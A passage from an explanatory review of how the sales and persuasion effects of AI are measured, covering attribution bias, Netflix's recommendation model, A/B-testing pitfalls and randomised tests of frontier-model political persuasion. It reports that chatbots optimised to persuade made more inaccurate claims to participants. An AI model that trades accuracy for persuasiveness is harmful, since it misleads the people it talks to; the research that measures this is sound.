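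Attribution would have favoured advertising to frequent customers, who click and then buy. This is the same mistake as sending coupons to the most likely buyers. A company also can't safely train an AI system to maximise attributed sales, because the system would learn to find people who need no persuading. However, eBay is very well known, and a small shop that nobody searches for by name could get much more from the same advertisements.

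### Separating taste from recommendations at Netflix

A statistical model can do better than simple attribution if people see different things partly by chance. The Netflix model by Zielnicki and colleagues, revised in June 2026, relies on this. It covers about two million American users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. Each day, a user either picks a title or watches nothing. The appeal of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

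$$v_{ijt}=\underbrace{A_{it}B_j^{\top}}_{\text{taste}}+\underbrace{\sum_r \beta_{jr}\,\mathbf 1\{j\in C_{irt}\}}_{\text{recommendation}},$$

and the chance that she picks it is

$$P_{ijt}=\frac{e^{v_{ijt}}}{1+\sum_k e^{v_{ikt}}}.$$

In the taste term, $B_j$ is a list of numbers describing the title, which the model learns from what people watch together. $A_{it}$ describes how much the user likes each of these features, based on everything she has watched so far. The second term adds a bonus $\beta_{jr}$ if Netflix shows her the title in position $r$, which can be the large banner at the top, the 25 most prominent places or the top 100. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of watching nothing.

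Estimating the bonus requires users with the same taste who saw different recommendations. Netflix has some, because its recommender shows certain titles partly at random so that the company can learn how people respond. The estimate relies on the assumption that, after adjusting for the user and title data available to the recommender, the remaining differences in what people saw are unrelated to what they wanted. If the recommender used information missing from the model, such as a trailer the user had just played, the estimate would include some of the effect of the user's taste as an effect of the recommendation.

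A similar assumption failed at Facebook, but this one is better supported because some of the variation is deliberately random. The model also produced similar bonuses when Zielnicki and colleagues fitted it to data from a randomised experiment instead.

That experiment also provided the main check on the model. For five weeks, Netflix gave eight groups of about a million users each slightly different recommendations. Each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or series, and fewer of the others. The researchers then measured what share of the viewing lost by the titles shown less often moved to each of the other titles. If the titles shown less often lost 100 plays and another title gained 5 of them, that title's share was 5%. The model predicted these shares without using data from the eight groups, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shares.

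This is good evidence that the model can identify which titles viewers substitute for each other. It is weaker evidence for the size of a total effect, since predictions that were all double the true effects could have the same correlation. The experiment also made only changes of the size Netflix routinely tests, while the model's best-known results come from replacing every recommendation at once.

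Those results are an estimated 12% loss of engagement with a popularity list and a 4% loss with an algorithm from about ten years earlier, where engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The 12% could be too low, because the bonuses reflect people's trust in today's recommendations, and people would probably trust a worse list less. It could also be too high, because the model does not account for people searching harder when the homepage gets worse, as Alibaba's customers did. The 4% might be smaller against a well-tuned version of the old algorithm, since the researchers used a basic one. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and have a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

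### What the split of the viewing gap assumes

The same model produced the split of the viewing gap into selection (51.3%), exposure (6.8%) and targeting (41.9%). An invented title shows how the split works. Suppose that a recommendation doubles the odds of watching it:

| Chance of watching | Average user | User whom Netflix targets |
|---|---|---|
| Without a recommendation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| With a recommendation | 2.0% | 18.2% |

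An average user without a recommendation has a 1.0% chance of watching, and a targeted user with one has an 18.2% chance, a gap of 17.2 percentage points. Selection accounts for 9 points (52%) of the gap, because targeted users would have been more likely to watch even without a recommendation. Exposure accounts for 1 point (6%), which is how much a recommendation adds for an average user. Targeting accounts for the remaining 7.2 points (42%), because a recommendation adds 8.2 points for a targeted user instead of 1.

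These shares are very close to Netflix's, although nobody in the example is unusually easy to influence. The recommendation doubles the odds for everyone, and doubling adds more percentage points when the chance is already higher. In the Netflix model, Zielnicki and colleagues likewise give each title the same bonus for all users, so responses differ only because of people's tastes and the other titles available to them.

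The 41.9% mostly follows from the assumption that a recommendation multiplies the odds by the same factor for fans and everyone else, so it doesn't show that Netflix has learned who is most open to suggestion. If fans would usually have found the title by themselves, the true factor for them is smaller, and so is the share due to targeting. Testing this would require recommending the same title at random to people with strong and weak tastes for it and estimating the bonus separately for each group.

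Subscribers pay nothing extra for a title, so the model can't give a price equivalent either.

### Brands that assistants recommend

Logs are even less informative about AI assistants. If ChatGPT recommends a running watch and the user then searches for the brand on Google and buys the watch from a shop, last-click attribution would credit Google with the sale.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, tried to trace this path with a panel of people who let a company record their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They looked at what each person did in the seven days after an assistant named a brand, and compared it with the same person's behaviour in three earlier weeks. The table covers people who had shown no interest in the brand online in the week before:

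| Behaviour in a week | After a recommendation | After a passing mention |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% → 7.2% (+4.3 pp) | 2.5% → 4.3% (+1.8 pp) |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% → 5.5% (+2.4 pp) | 2.7% → 3.8% (+1.1 pp) |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% → 1.8% (+1.0 pp) | 0.4% → 0.7% (+0.3 pp) |

Leaving out existing customers matters because assistants often mention brands that people already use, as in "your Netflix download". Across all mentions, visits to the brand's website were 1.7 points above normal in the three days before the conversation, so part of any later rise can't be due to the conversation.

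A second control accounts for people who were already shopping. Someone who asks about watches will probably look at watches whatever the assistant recommends, which should also raise searches for brands it left out. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for the recommended brands. The results also held among people with no recorded interest in the product category in the previous week, and when the assistant was the first to mention the brand (+3.4 points for searches).

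These controls rule out several simple explanations, but not the central one, that users would have searched for the recommended brand anyway. An assistant chooses brands to suit the request. If someone wants a watch for long mountain runs, it may name the brand she would soon have found herself and leave out brands she would never have considered. The omitted brands are then a poor guide to whether she would have searched for the recommended one without the recommendation. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that a sudden interest in a particular brand could have led to both the recommendation and the search, and that only a randomised design could exclude this.

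Differences between users can be misleading, as a comparison between assistants in the same data shows. Searches rose by 6.6 points after a recommendation from ChatGPT and by 1.5 after one from Gemini. Among people who used both, the difference was not significant, although the interval is wide (−3.6 to +1.9 points). ChatGPT's users seem to be more active online. After a fault in spring 2026 made ChatGPT mention fantasy creatures in unrelated answers, its users were also about three times as likely as Gemini's to search for a creature the assistant had named. A similar fault involving brands would be very useful to researchers, because the mentions would be unrelated to what users wanted.

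The paper is also hard to check because the two researchers withheld the number of people in the panel and in every analysis, on the grounds that these figures are commercially sensitive. The 95% interval for the rise in searches, 3.1 to 5.5 points, is about as wide as 2,000 independent recommendations would give, so the result probably doesn't depend on only a few cases. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how assistants present brands and how people respond. The company benefits if businesses believe that assistants bring them customers whom ordinary tools miss. That is a good reason to want the sample sizes and an independent replication, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

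The panel supports a more modest conclusion, that people often look up a brand soon after an assistant recommends it and that click records miss most of these lookups. It can't show how many people would have looked up the brand anyway, or whether a magazine's list of best watches would have had the same effect. The researchers also didn't observe any purchases.

### Purchases after a click in ChatGPT

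*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) uses purchase data from 973 online shops from August 2024 to July 2025, when the links in ChatGPT's answers were unpaid. Visitors who arrived through these links made about 50,000 purchases, compared with 164 million by visitors from other sources. After a year, ChatGPT still supplied less than 0.2% of the shops' traffic.

In the last six months of the data, about 1.1% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.5% of all visits. The raw figures mix different kinds of shop, so the researchers adjusted for the website, the device and the month. The table shows how other sources of visitors compared with ChatGPT after this adjustment:

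| Source of the visit | Odds of a purchase | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate links | 86% higher | $3.57 more |
| Paid search | 45% higher | $1.95 more |
| Direct visits | 33% higher | $3.07 more |
| Email | 32% higher | $2.69 more |
| Links from other websites | 24% higher | $1.61 more |
| Unpaid search | 13% higher | $1.01 more |
| Paid social media | 53% lower | $0.72 less |

The gap with unpaid search is the least certain, and it was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses. ChatGPT did relatively better for complicated products, where visitors it referred were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search, email or direct visits. The purchase rate among all ChatGPT visitors rose over the year, but their average order got smaller.

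The study is a useful correction to reports from marketing firms that visitors from ChatGPT buy several times as often as visitors from search. Its sample is much larger than theirs, and the ranking was the same in most of the alternative analyses. It shows that ChatGPT was a very small direct source of sales in its first year of sending shoppers to these websites. Grips Intelligence, a market research company that employs Kaiser, supplied the data.

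But a purchase rate depends on who arrives, and is weak evidence of what persuaded them. Many people who open a shop's email are existing customers, and those who type in its address already know it. eBay's advertisements on its own name would have had a high purchase rate while adding almost nothing. ChatGPT's incremental effect per purchase could therefore be larger despite its lower rate, if more of its visitors were new to the shop, but it could also be smaller. Kaiser and Schulze call their results descriptive and warn that last-click data understate what ChatGPT contributes before the last click.

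The figures also end before ChatGPT introduced instant checkout and advertisements, so they are a poor guide to how much it sells now.

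## Errors that remain in randomised tests

Random assignment removes the selection bias in ordinary sales records, but a randomised test can still give an imprecise result, measure the wrong outcome, or find an effect that does not last. These errors can be large enough to reverse a comparison between AI and a discount.

### Rare purchases and noisy spending

Most people who see an advertisement buy nothing, and those who do buy spend very different amounts. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, calculated how hard this makes measurement, using 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Their typical retail campaign cost $0.14 per person. With a 50% margin, it had to raise sales by $0.35 per person, or 5%, to earn a return of 25%. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75. With $N$ people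 in each group, the expected ratio of the effect to its standard error is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\times\frac{0.35}{75}.$$

A million people per group gives a ratio of 3.3, which is usually enough to detect the effect. With 100,000 per group, the ratio is 1.04, and the test would miss this highly profitable campaign 74% of the time. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. Such an interval could run from a 50% loss to a 50% gain. The results may not apply to small firms or new products, whose sales can respond more to advertising.

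Facebook's experiments can also miss effects of a typical size. Gordon and colleagues calculate that about three quarters of 1,673 experiments had at least an even chance of detecting a 10% increase in the outcome, but the median effect on purchases in their data was only about 5%.

In the invented shop, with 10,000 visitors in each group, the 0.6 pp gain from the personalised list has a standard error of 0.29 pp, so the test would detect it only about 55% of the time. The discount reduces that gain by 0.3 pp, and the test would detect this reduction about 11% of the time. The personalised list at full price earns £950 more profit per 10,000 visitors than the generic list with 10% off, but the 95% interval runs from £110 less to £2,010 more.

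As with the loan letters, a small test that finds an effect will usually exaggerate it. If the shop looked only at significant results, the personalised list would appear to add 0.81 pp on average instead of 0.6. Assuming the discount's effect is known, this would raise the list's price equivalent from 4% to 5.4%.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, describe a published test with 919 visits that found rounded buttons raised the click rate by 55%. With so few visits, only a lift of about 50% or more could have been statistically significant. The researchers repeated the test on three websites with roughly two to three million users each and found lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

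The usual remedy is to choose the sample size before the test. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample. Even very large websites can fall short. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026), by Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, covers eight replications of popular design changes with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims, and the researchers still had to use outcomes such as clicks because they could not measure purchases or revenue precisely enough.

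### Choosing the best of many messages

A company that tests many messages and reports the best result is likely to overstate the effect, even with large groups. Suppose the shop tries ten AI-written product descriptions on 10,000 visitors each, and all ten sell as well as the standard text, at 4.0%. By chance, the best one will appear to sell about 0.3 pp better on average. With a hundred descriptions, the apparent gain is about 0.5 pp, nearly as much as personalisation really adds in the example.

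Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this error from the cost of choosing the wrong message. If $\hat k$ is the message that did best in the test and $k^*$ is the one that is truly best, then

$$\text{exaggeration}=\hat\mu_{\hat k}-\mu_{\hat k},\qquad \text{regret}=\mu_{k^*}-\mu_{\hat k},$$

where $\mu$ is a message's true average outcome and $\hat\mu$ its average in the test. In the example with ten equally good descriptions, regret is zero, because any choice is as good as another, but the shop still expects sales that will never come.

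A company can choose the winner with half of the data and estimate its effect with the other half, instead of testing it again on new customers. Cross-fitting does this twice, swapping the halves the second time, and averages the two estimates. But choosing with less data leads to more mistakes. In the invented shop's comparison of two lists at full price, using half of the visitors raises the chance of picking the worse list from about 2% to 7%. It therefore makes sense to choose with all the data and correct only the sales forecast. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, no correction was best for every purpose, and the uncorrected estimate did well when one option was far ahead.

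Another remedy, shrinkage, moves a surprising estimate towards what similar changes usually achieve. If past changes had true effects that averaged zero with variance $v$, and the new estimate $\hat\tau$ has standard error $s$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\tau\times\frac{v}{v+s^2}.$$

Suppose the shop measures a gain of 0.6 pp with a standard error of 0.29 pp. The corrected gain is less than 0.07 pp if the true effects of past changes typically varied by 0.1 pp, and 0.45 pp if they varied by 0.5 pp. *Overcoming the winner’s curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that adding up the uncorrected effects of launched features can significantly overstate a team's impact, and that a Bayesian estimate avoids this if its assumptions about true effects are right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) bases those assumptions on data. A company with a long record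 of website tests can do that, but one testing its first sales chatbot has little relevant data.

Companies can also produce false winners by analysing a test in several ways until a result looks significant, or by stopping it early when one does. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* describes a study of this practice, known as p-hacking, in which 57% of marketers analysed their data incorrectly.

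### Different advertisements, different audiences

When an advertiser tests two advertisements on Facebook or Google, the test is only partly randomised. The platform randomly decides which of the two each user is eligible to see, but its software then shows each advertisement to the eligible users most likely to respond to it. The two advertisements therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

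In 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit on Facebook (*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, 2024). Women made up 52.2% of the users who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers but 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers, although nobody had asked Facebook to target by gender. The difference is small, and an advertiser could adjust for it if gender were all that mattered, but Facebook's software also chooses who sees each advertisement using a great deal of information that advertisers never see.

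A hypothetical test of an AI-written pitch against a 10% discount shows how much damage this can do:

| Advertisement | Keen shoppers who buy | Occasional shoppers who buy | Keen shoppers in the audience | Overall purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written pitch | 10% | 2% | 70% | 7.6% |
| 10% off | 11% | 3% | 40% | 6.2% |

The discount works better for both kinds of shopper, but the pitch appears to work better overall because the software showed it to more people who were going to buy anyway. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

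Adding a control group for each advertisement gives the correct effect of the pitch among people who would see the pitch, and of the discount among people who would see the discount. But the difference between those two effects still reflects differences in audience as well as in message.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the characteristics of users in different test groups across Meta's platforms, and counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 181,890 tests of one advertisement against another, 22% of the differences were that large, compared with 0.16% in 3,204 tests of an advertisement against none.

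Four of the five researchers work for Meta, at least part time, and they argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because an advertiser who will run the winning ad on Facebook wants to know how it will do with Facebook's targeting. Such a test can help predict a campaign's results, but it cannot show whether a message written by AI is more persuasive than a discount or a message written by a marketing department.

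Burtch and colleagues found that giving both advertisements identical settings, including budget, bidding, audience and placement, greatly reduced the imbalance. They found none in the tests with the most closely matched settings. But the main sample had only three such tests, and a search through two years of tests found 17 more, so the remedy has been tested little. A shop that emails its own customers can avoid the problem altogether, because no auction decides who gets which message.

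The title of Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues' *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (2025) suggests that academic researchers have made the same mistake as advertisers. An uneven split is one warning sign. Kohavi and colleagues point to a study of Google advertisements in which the two versions should have had equal numbers of views but got 65,495 and 83,331, a gap that chance would almost never produce. An even split proves little, though, because two audiences of the same size can still contain different kinds of people.

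### Finding the people an advertisement would have reached

In a test of one advertisement against none, often 3% or fewer of the eligible people see the advertisement. The company knows who saw it in the treatment group but not who would have seen it in the control group. It can divide the difference between the whole groups by the share who saw the advertisement, as in the analysis of the AI-written push messages, but everyone who did not see it adds noise. If purchases vary equally among people who see the advertisement and people who do not, this method needs about 33 times as many people at 3% exposure as a direct comparison between only the people who saw it and those who would have seen it.

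Advertisers used to identify the right people by showing the control group a charity's advertisement. This fails when software chooses the audience, because it looks for people who like charities. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, propose a better method:

1. The platform randomly assigns each user to the treatment or control group.
2. When a user opens a page, the platform simulates an auction that includes the advertisement, whichever group the user is in.
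3. If the advertisement wins the simulation, the platform records that this user would probably have seen it.
4. It then runs the real auction, leaving the advertisement out for control users, who see whatever wins instead.
5. The company compares only the recorded users in the two groups.

Johnson and colleagues used the method to test advertisements that a sports retailer showed to people who had already looked at its products. These people might well have bought anyway, but the advertisements still raised sales by 10.8%. That figure may include sales that the retailer kept from its competitors, because some control users will have seen a competitor's advertisement in place of the retailer's. Showing control users a charity's advertisement instead would have hidden this part of the effect.

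Ghost ads measure one advertisement's effect on the people it reaches, but they don't make the audiences of two advertisements comparable, so divergent delivery remains a problem.

A shop could apply the same principle to a sales chatbot by showing every visitor the same chat button and randomising only those who click it. Half of them might get the AI's pitch and the other half a standard one. Visitors who ignore the button would then add no noise to the comparison.

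### Clicks, coupons and sales

Companies that measure clicks or visits instead of purchases, as Meta did with AdLlama, may count people who are merely curious.

*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) compared visits with conversions, which include purchases and sign-ups, in 432 experiments on Google's advertising network. The median campaign raised visits by 17% and conversions by 8%. Within campaigns, a 10% increase in visits typically went with a 5.1% increase in conversions. If clicks on Facebook behaved the same way, the 6.7% gain in clicks from Meta's AdLlama would mean only about 3% more purchases. Facebook may be different, and the ratio varied between campaigns. An advertiser should check in its own experiments how well clicks predict extra sales before using them as a substitute.

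Counting redemptions can understate the effect of a discount. *A/B Test Results* summarises an experiment by Gopalakrishnan and Park (2021) in which a coupon raised the share of low-spending customers who bought something from 1.00% to 2.57%, although only 0.52% redeemed it. Counting redemptions would have missed at least two thirds of the increase. The ticket marketplace showed a similar pattern. A company that compared clicks on an AI-written advertisement with redemptions of a coupon would overstate the advertisement's effect and understate the coupon's.

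### Effects that fade, last or borrow from next month

A promotion can bring forward a purchase that a customer would have made later. The invented shop's 10% discount raises profit by only £250 per 10,000 visitors, and that gain disappears if 13 of its 150 extra buyers would otherwise have bought at full price the following month. The personalised list at full price adds £1,200, which would disappear only if all 60 of its extra buyers had bought early.

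A temporary discount can also change how people shop afterwards. *The long-term and spillover effects of price promotions on retailing platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment on Alibaba with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. For a month in spring 2016, the platform randomly chose which customers got discounts on products they had left in their shopping carts. Such discounts give customers a good reason to leave products in their carts again. According to Olin Business School's *Olin study* (2019), the discounts raised sales in the short term but had unintended consequences for customers' later behaviour. Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, warned that charging customers different prices "may backfire in the long run".

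The effects of advertising without a discount vary after a campaign ends. In Johnson and colleagues' Google experiments, the effect on visits kept growing in the four weeks after 58% of the campaigns and showed no clear change after 10%. It shrank after the other 32%, which suggests that those campaigns had partly brought later visits forward. A company therefore can't apply one standard correction to every short test.

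The effect of an AI feature, such as a personalised video greeting, may fade as the novelty wears off. An effect can also grow if a recommender collects more data about a customer or she comes to trust it. A one-day test of push messages or a single session with a chatbot cannot measure either change.

A company can measure later effects by keeping the original groups and following them after the promotion ends. It can also leave a small random group without the AI for months, as with targeted promotions. But a longer follow-up includes more unrelated purchases. If spending is independent from week to week, measuring for four weeks instead of one doubles the standard error, although the effect may be no larger.

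### Sales taken from other sellers

Sellers in an experiment can compete for customers, just as the invented shop's visitors competed for the last lamps. Suppose two similar sellers on a marketplace have 400 sales each, and the marketplace gives one of them an AI sales assistant. That seller gains 60 sales, 40 of them from the other seller. The comparison shows 460 sales against 360, a difference of 100, but the marketplace has gained only 20. If both sellers had the assistant and took the same number of customers from each other, each would gain 20 sales, a fifth of the difference measured in the test.

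Fang and colleagues studied a cross-border retailer that tested AI-written titles in Google's advertisements. The retailer randomised products, so when Google showed the retitled products less often, some customers may have bought the retailer's other products instead. If so, the test overstated the harm from the new titles to the retailer as a whole.

A marketplace can reduce this error by randomising whole towns or product categories, so that close competitors are in the same group. This lowers precision, since there are far fewer towns than customers.

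Discounts also take sales from competitors, and whether this counts as an error depends on whose gain the test should measure. For a single seller, a customer taken from a rival is a real gain, though it may not last if the rival buys the same AI.

### When sellers change their prices

Sellers rarely change their prices because of a small experiment, but they probably will if AI advice becomes common. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) examines this in a mathematical model with three products of high, middle and low quality. An ordinary shop sells two of them. An AI assistant has access to all three and to each customer's preferences, and recommends the two that suit her best. Customers then choose for themselves, but give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out.

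If the shop sells the high- and low-quality products, the assistant brings in a closer competitor and both of the shop's prices fall. If the shop sells the high- and middle-quality products, both prices can rise. Some customers see the middle-quality product next to the best one, and others see it next to the cheapest. Its seller can set only one price, and may prefer to earn more from the first group than to cut the price for the second.

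Some customers end up worse off even when prices fall. Suppose a customer values the best product at £100 and used to buy it for £50, which left her £50 better off. After AI advice becomes common, its price drops to £48, but the assistant also recommends a product that she values at £85 and that costs £38. The best product is still the better choice, because it would leave her £52 better off and the other would leave her £47 better off. But the two prices differ by a larger proportion than the two values do, so she gives more weight to price. If she gives value only 60% of its proper weight, the best product seems worth £12 more than its price and the other seems worth £13 more. She buys the other product and ends up £3 worse off than before, although the assistant ranked the products correctly.

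Guo and colleagues do not test this theory on real prices, but it shows that an experiment at today's prices could get even the direction of AI's long-run effect on customers wrong. Testing the theory would require introducing the assistant in whole markets for long enough that sellers respond, and recording prices as well as purchases.

### Which errors favour AI and which favour discounts

Comparing the best-performing AI message with the best-performing discount tends to favour AI, because a model can write hundreds of messages and a shop will seldom test more than a few discounts. Measuring clicks instead of purchases also favours AI when a lively message attracts people who don't buy. Counting only redeemed coupons has the same effect, as does running a short test if the novelty of the AI messages later wears off.

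A short test can also favour discounts, since it counts purchases that customers would have made later at full price. Judging a small test by statistical significance favours them too. The invented shop would almost always detect the 1.5 pp effect of its discount but would miss the 0.6 pp effect of personalisation nearly half the time. It might then wrongly conclude that only the discount works.

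Divergent delivery can favour either AI or price cuts, depending on which advertisement the software shows to the keener buyers. Competition between sellers can also favour either, because it inflates the measured effect of whichever takes more sales from the control group. Price cuts may well do that as effectively as AI.

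## How the persuasiveness of frontier models is tested

AI companies, universities and government institutes run randomised tests of persuasion by frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. They worry mainly about elections, propaganda and fraud, so most of the tests concern politics or charity. Several are much larger than the experiments with sales chatbots, but none includes a discount.

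### A conversation compared with a message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a model instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

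These results are measured in points on the agreement scale. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100. This effect isn't comparable with a 10-point rise in the share of customers who buy.

In two of the three experiments, another group read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than reading its message, an increase of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as the conversations did.

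Some of the gap may come from the amount of material rather than the interaction itself. A nine-minute conversation can contain far more than 200 words of argument, and no group read a message as long as a conversation. A shop would have the same problem if it compared a sales chatbot with a two-line product description.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with conventional campaign advertising in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot or watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, about two thirds of the 20.3-point increase from the chatbots.

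The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but the video appeared as a blank page, so they used an estimate from an earlier study. The chatbots also took more of people's time, because they wrote 614 words in the median conversation and participants had to compose replies. A campaign with one minute of a voter's attention might do better with the video.

### Training, prompting and personal data

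Hackenburg and colleagues also compared different versions of the chatbots. The table shows how much each change added to the effect on opinions:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained on past conversations (open models) | +2.3 points |
| The same method with the developers' finished models | +0.6 points |
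| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated across models) | +1.6 points |
| Personal data about the user | +0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a language model behaves after its initial training. This difference had the largest effect in the table, although OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the newer version more persuasive about British politics.

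To make a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A company with records of sales conversations could train a chatbot in a similar way, as Meta did with clicks on advertisements.

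The gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims look more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

The advantage of the factual instruction may not carry over to other models. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no advantage overall. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. A test that gives every model the same prompt can therefore badly underestimate how persuasive some of them are.

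The last row of the table is closest to what companies mean by personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put each person's initial opinion and reasons for it into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such data and nine facts such as age and party, and used the same data to pick the best reply. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the average effect of a conversation, and no method added more than one point.

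Adapting to the listener may still help, because every chatbot in the study could read and answer what the person wrote, whether or not it had data about them. The 0.43 points measure what a file about someone adds to a chatbot that is already talking to them. The file also contained no purchase history, and in the mayonnaise study past purchases made targeting profitable while demographic data did not.

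### Why studies of personalised messages disagree

Earlier work was more encouraging. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits, such as extraversion. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

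Many of these tests compared a message that matched the reader with one written for somebody else. Participants saw one iPhone advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts, for example, and rated which was more effective. Extraverts preferred the first, but that doesn't show whether either would beat a good advertisement for everyone. If $m$ is the effect of a matched message, $w$ of one written for the wrong person and $g$ of a generic one, then

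$$m-w=(m-g)+(g-w).$$

Only the first term on the right is a gain from personalisation. The second is the harm from getting it wrong.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared three kinds of messages written by GPT-4: messages matched to facts about the reader such as age, gender and party, mismatched messages, and generic ones. On support for NATO, the matched message moved opinions by 5.62 points, the mismatched one by 0.96 and the generic one by 8.37. Personalisation thus seems to add 4.7 points compared with the mismatched message, but it takes away 2.8 compared with the generic one. Both differences are statistically significant. Across all four issues, the matched messages moved opinions by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, which is not a significant difference.

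Matz and colleagues included one comparison with generic advertisements. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement based on their most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. This resembles a price equivalent, but nobody paid anything, and the 95% interval runs from less than $10 to about $225. When the same people rated both advertisements, the gap was $58. For a pair of sneakers, the gap was about $5 between the two groups and $2 when the same people rated both advertisements, and neither was statistically significant.

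Researchers also disagree about which personal data help make messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz argued that demographic facts were always unlikely to help and that psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer that campaigns can actually get demographic data, and that age, race and party strongly shape political opinions. Both points seem fair. Unlike campaigns, online shops know what their customers have looked at and bought.

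The choice of outcome also matters, because a reader can easily admire an argument without changing her mind. Hackenburg and Margetts measured whether opinions changed, while Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive an advertisement was. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings. It scored real Facebook advertisements for their appeal to open-minded people and found that readers rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness.

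Newer results haven't settled whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two experiments, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did worst in both. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised its messages, so a pooled average from that literature is weak evidence about personalisation.

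### Opinions and actions

People can change their opinion without doing anything, but companies and campaigns usually want them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

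The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. In the first experiment, people also gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation. The researchers varied the bonus from £0.50 to £4, but this changed how much people could give, not the cost of signing, so the variation can't be used to calculate a price equivalent.

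Newer models, different petitions or different participants must explain some of the second experiment's higher figure, because one strategy used in both experiments also had a larger effect in the second. That strategy was an instruction to give facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. The second experiment's new strategies, which included helping people plan exactly when and how to act, may also have contributed to the increase. Nobody in either experiment got an ordinary written appeal, so the results don't show how much of the effect needed an AI.

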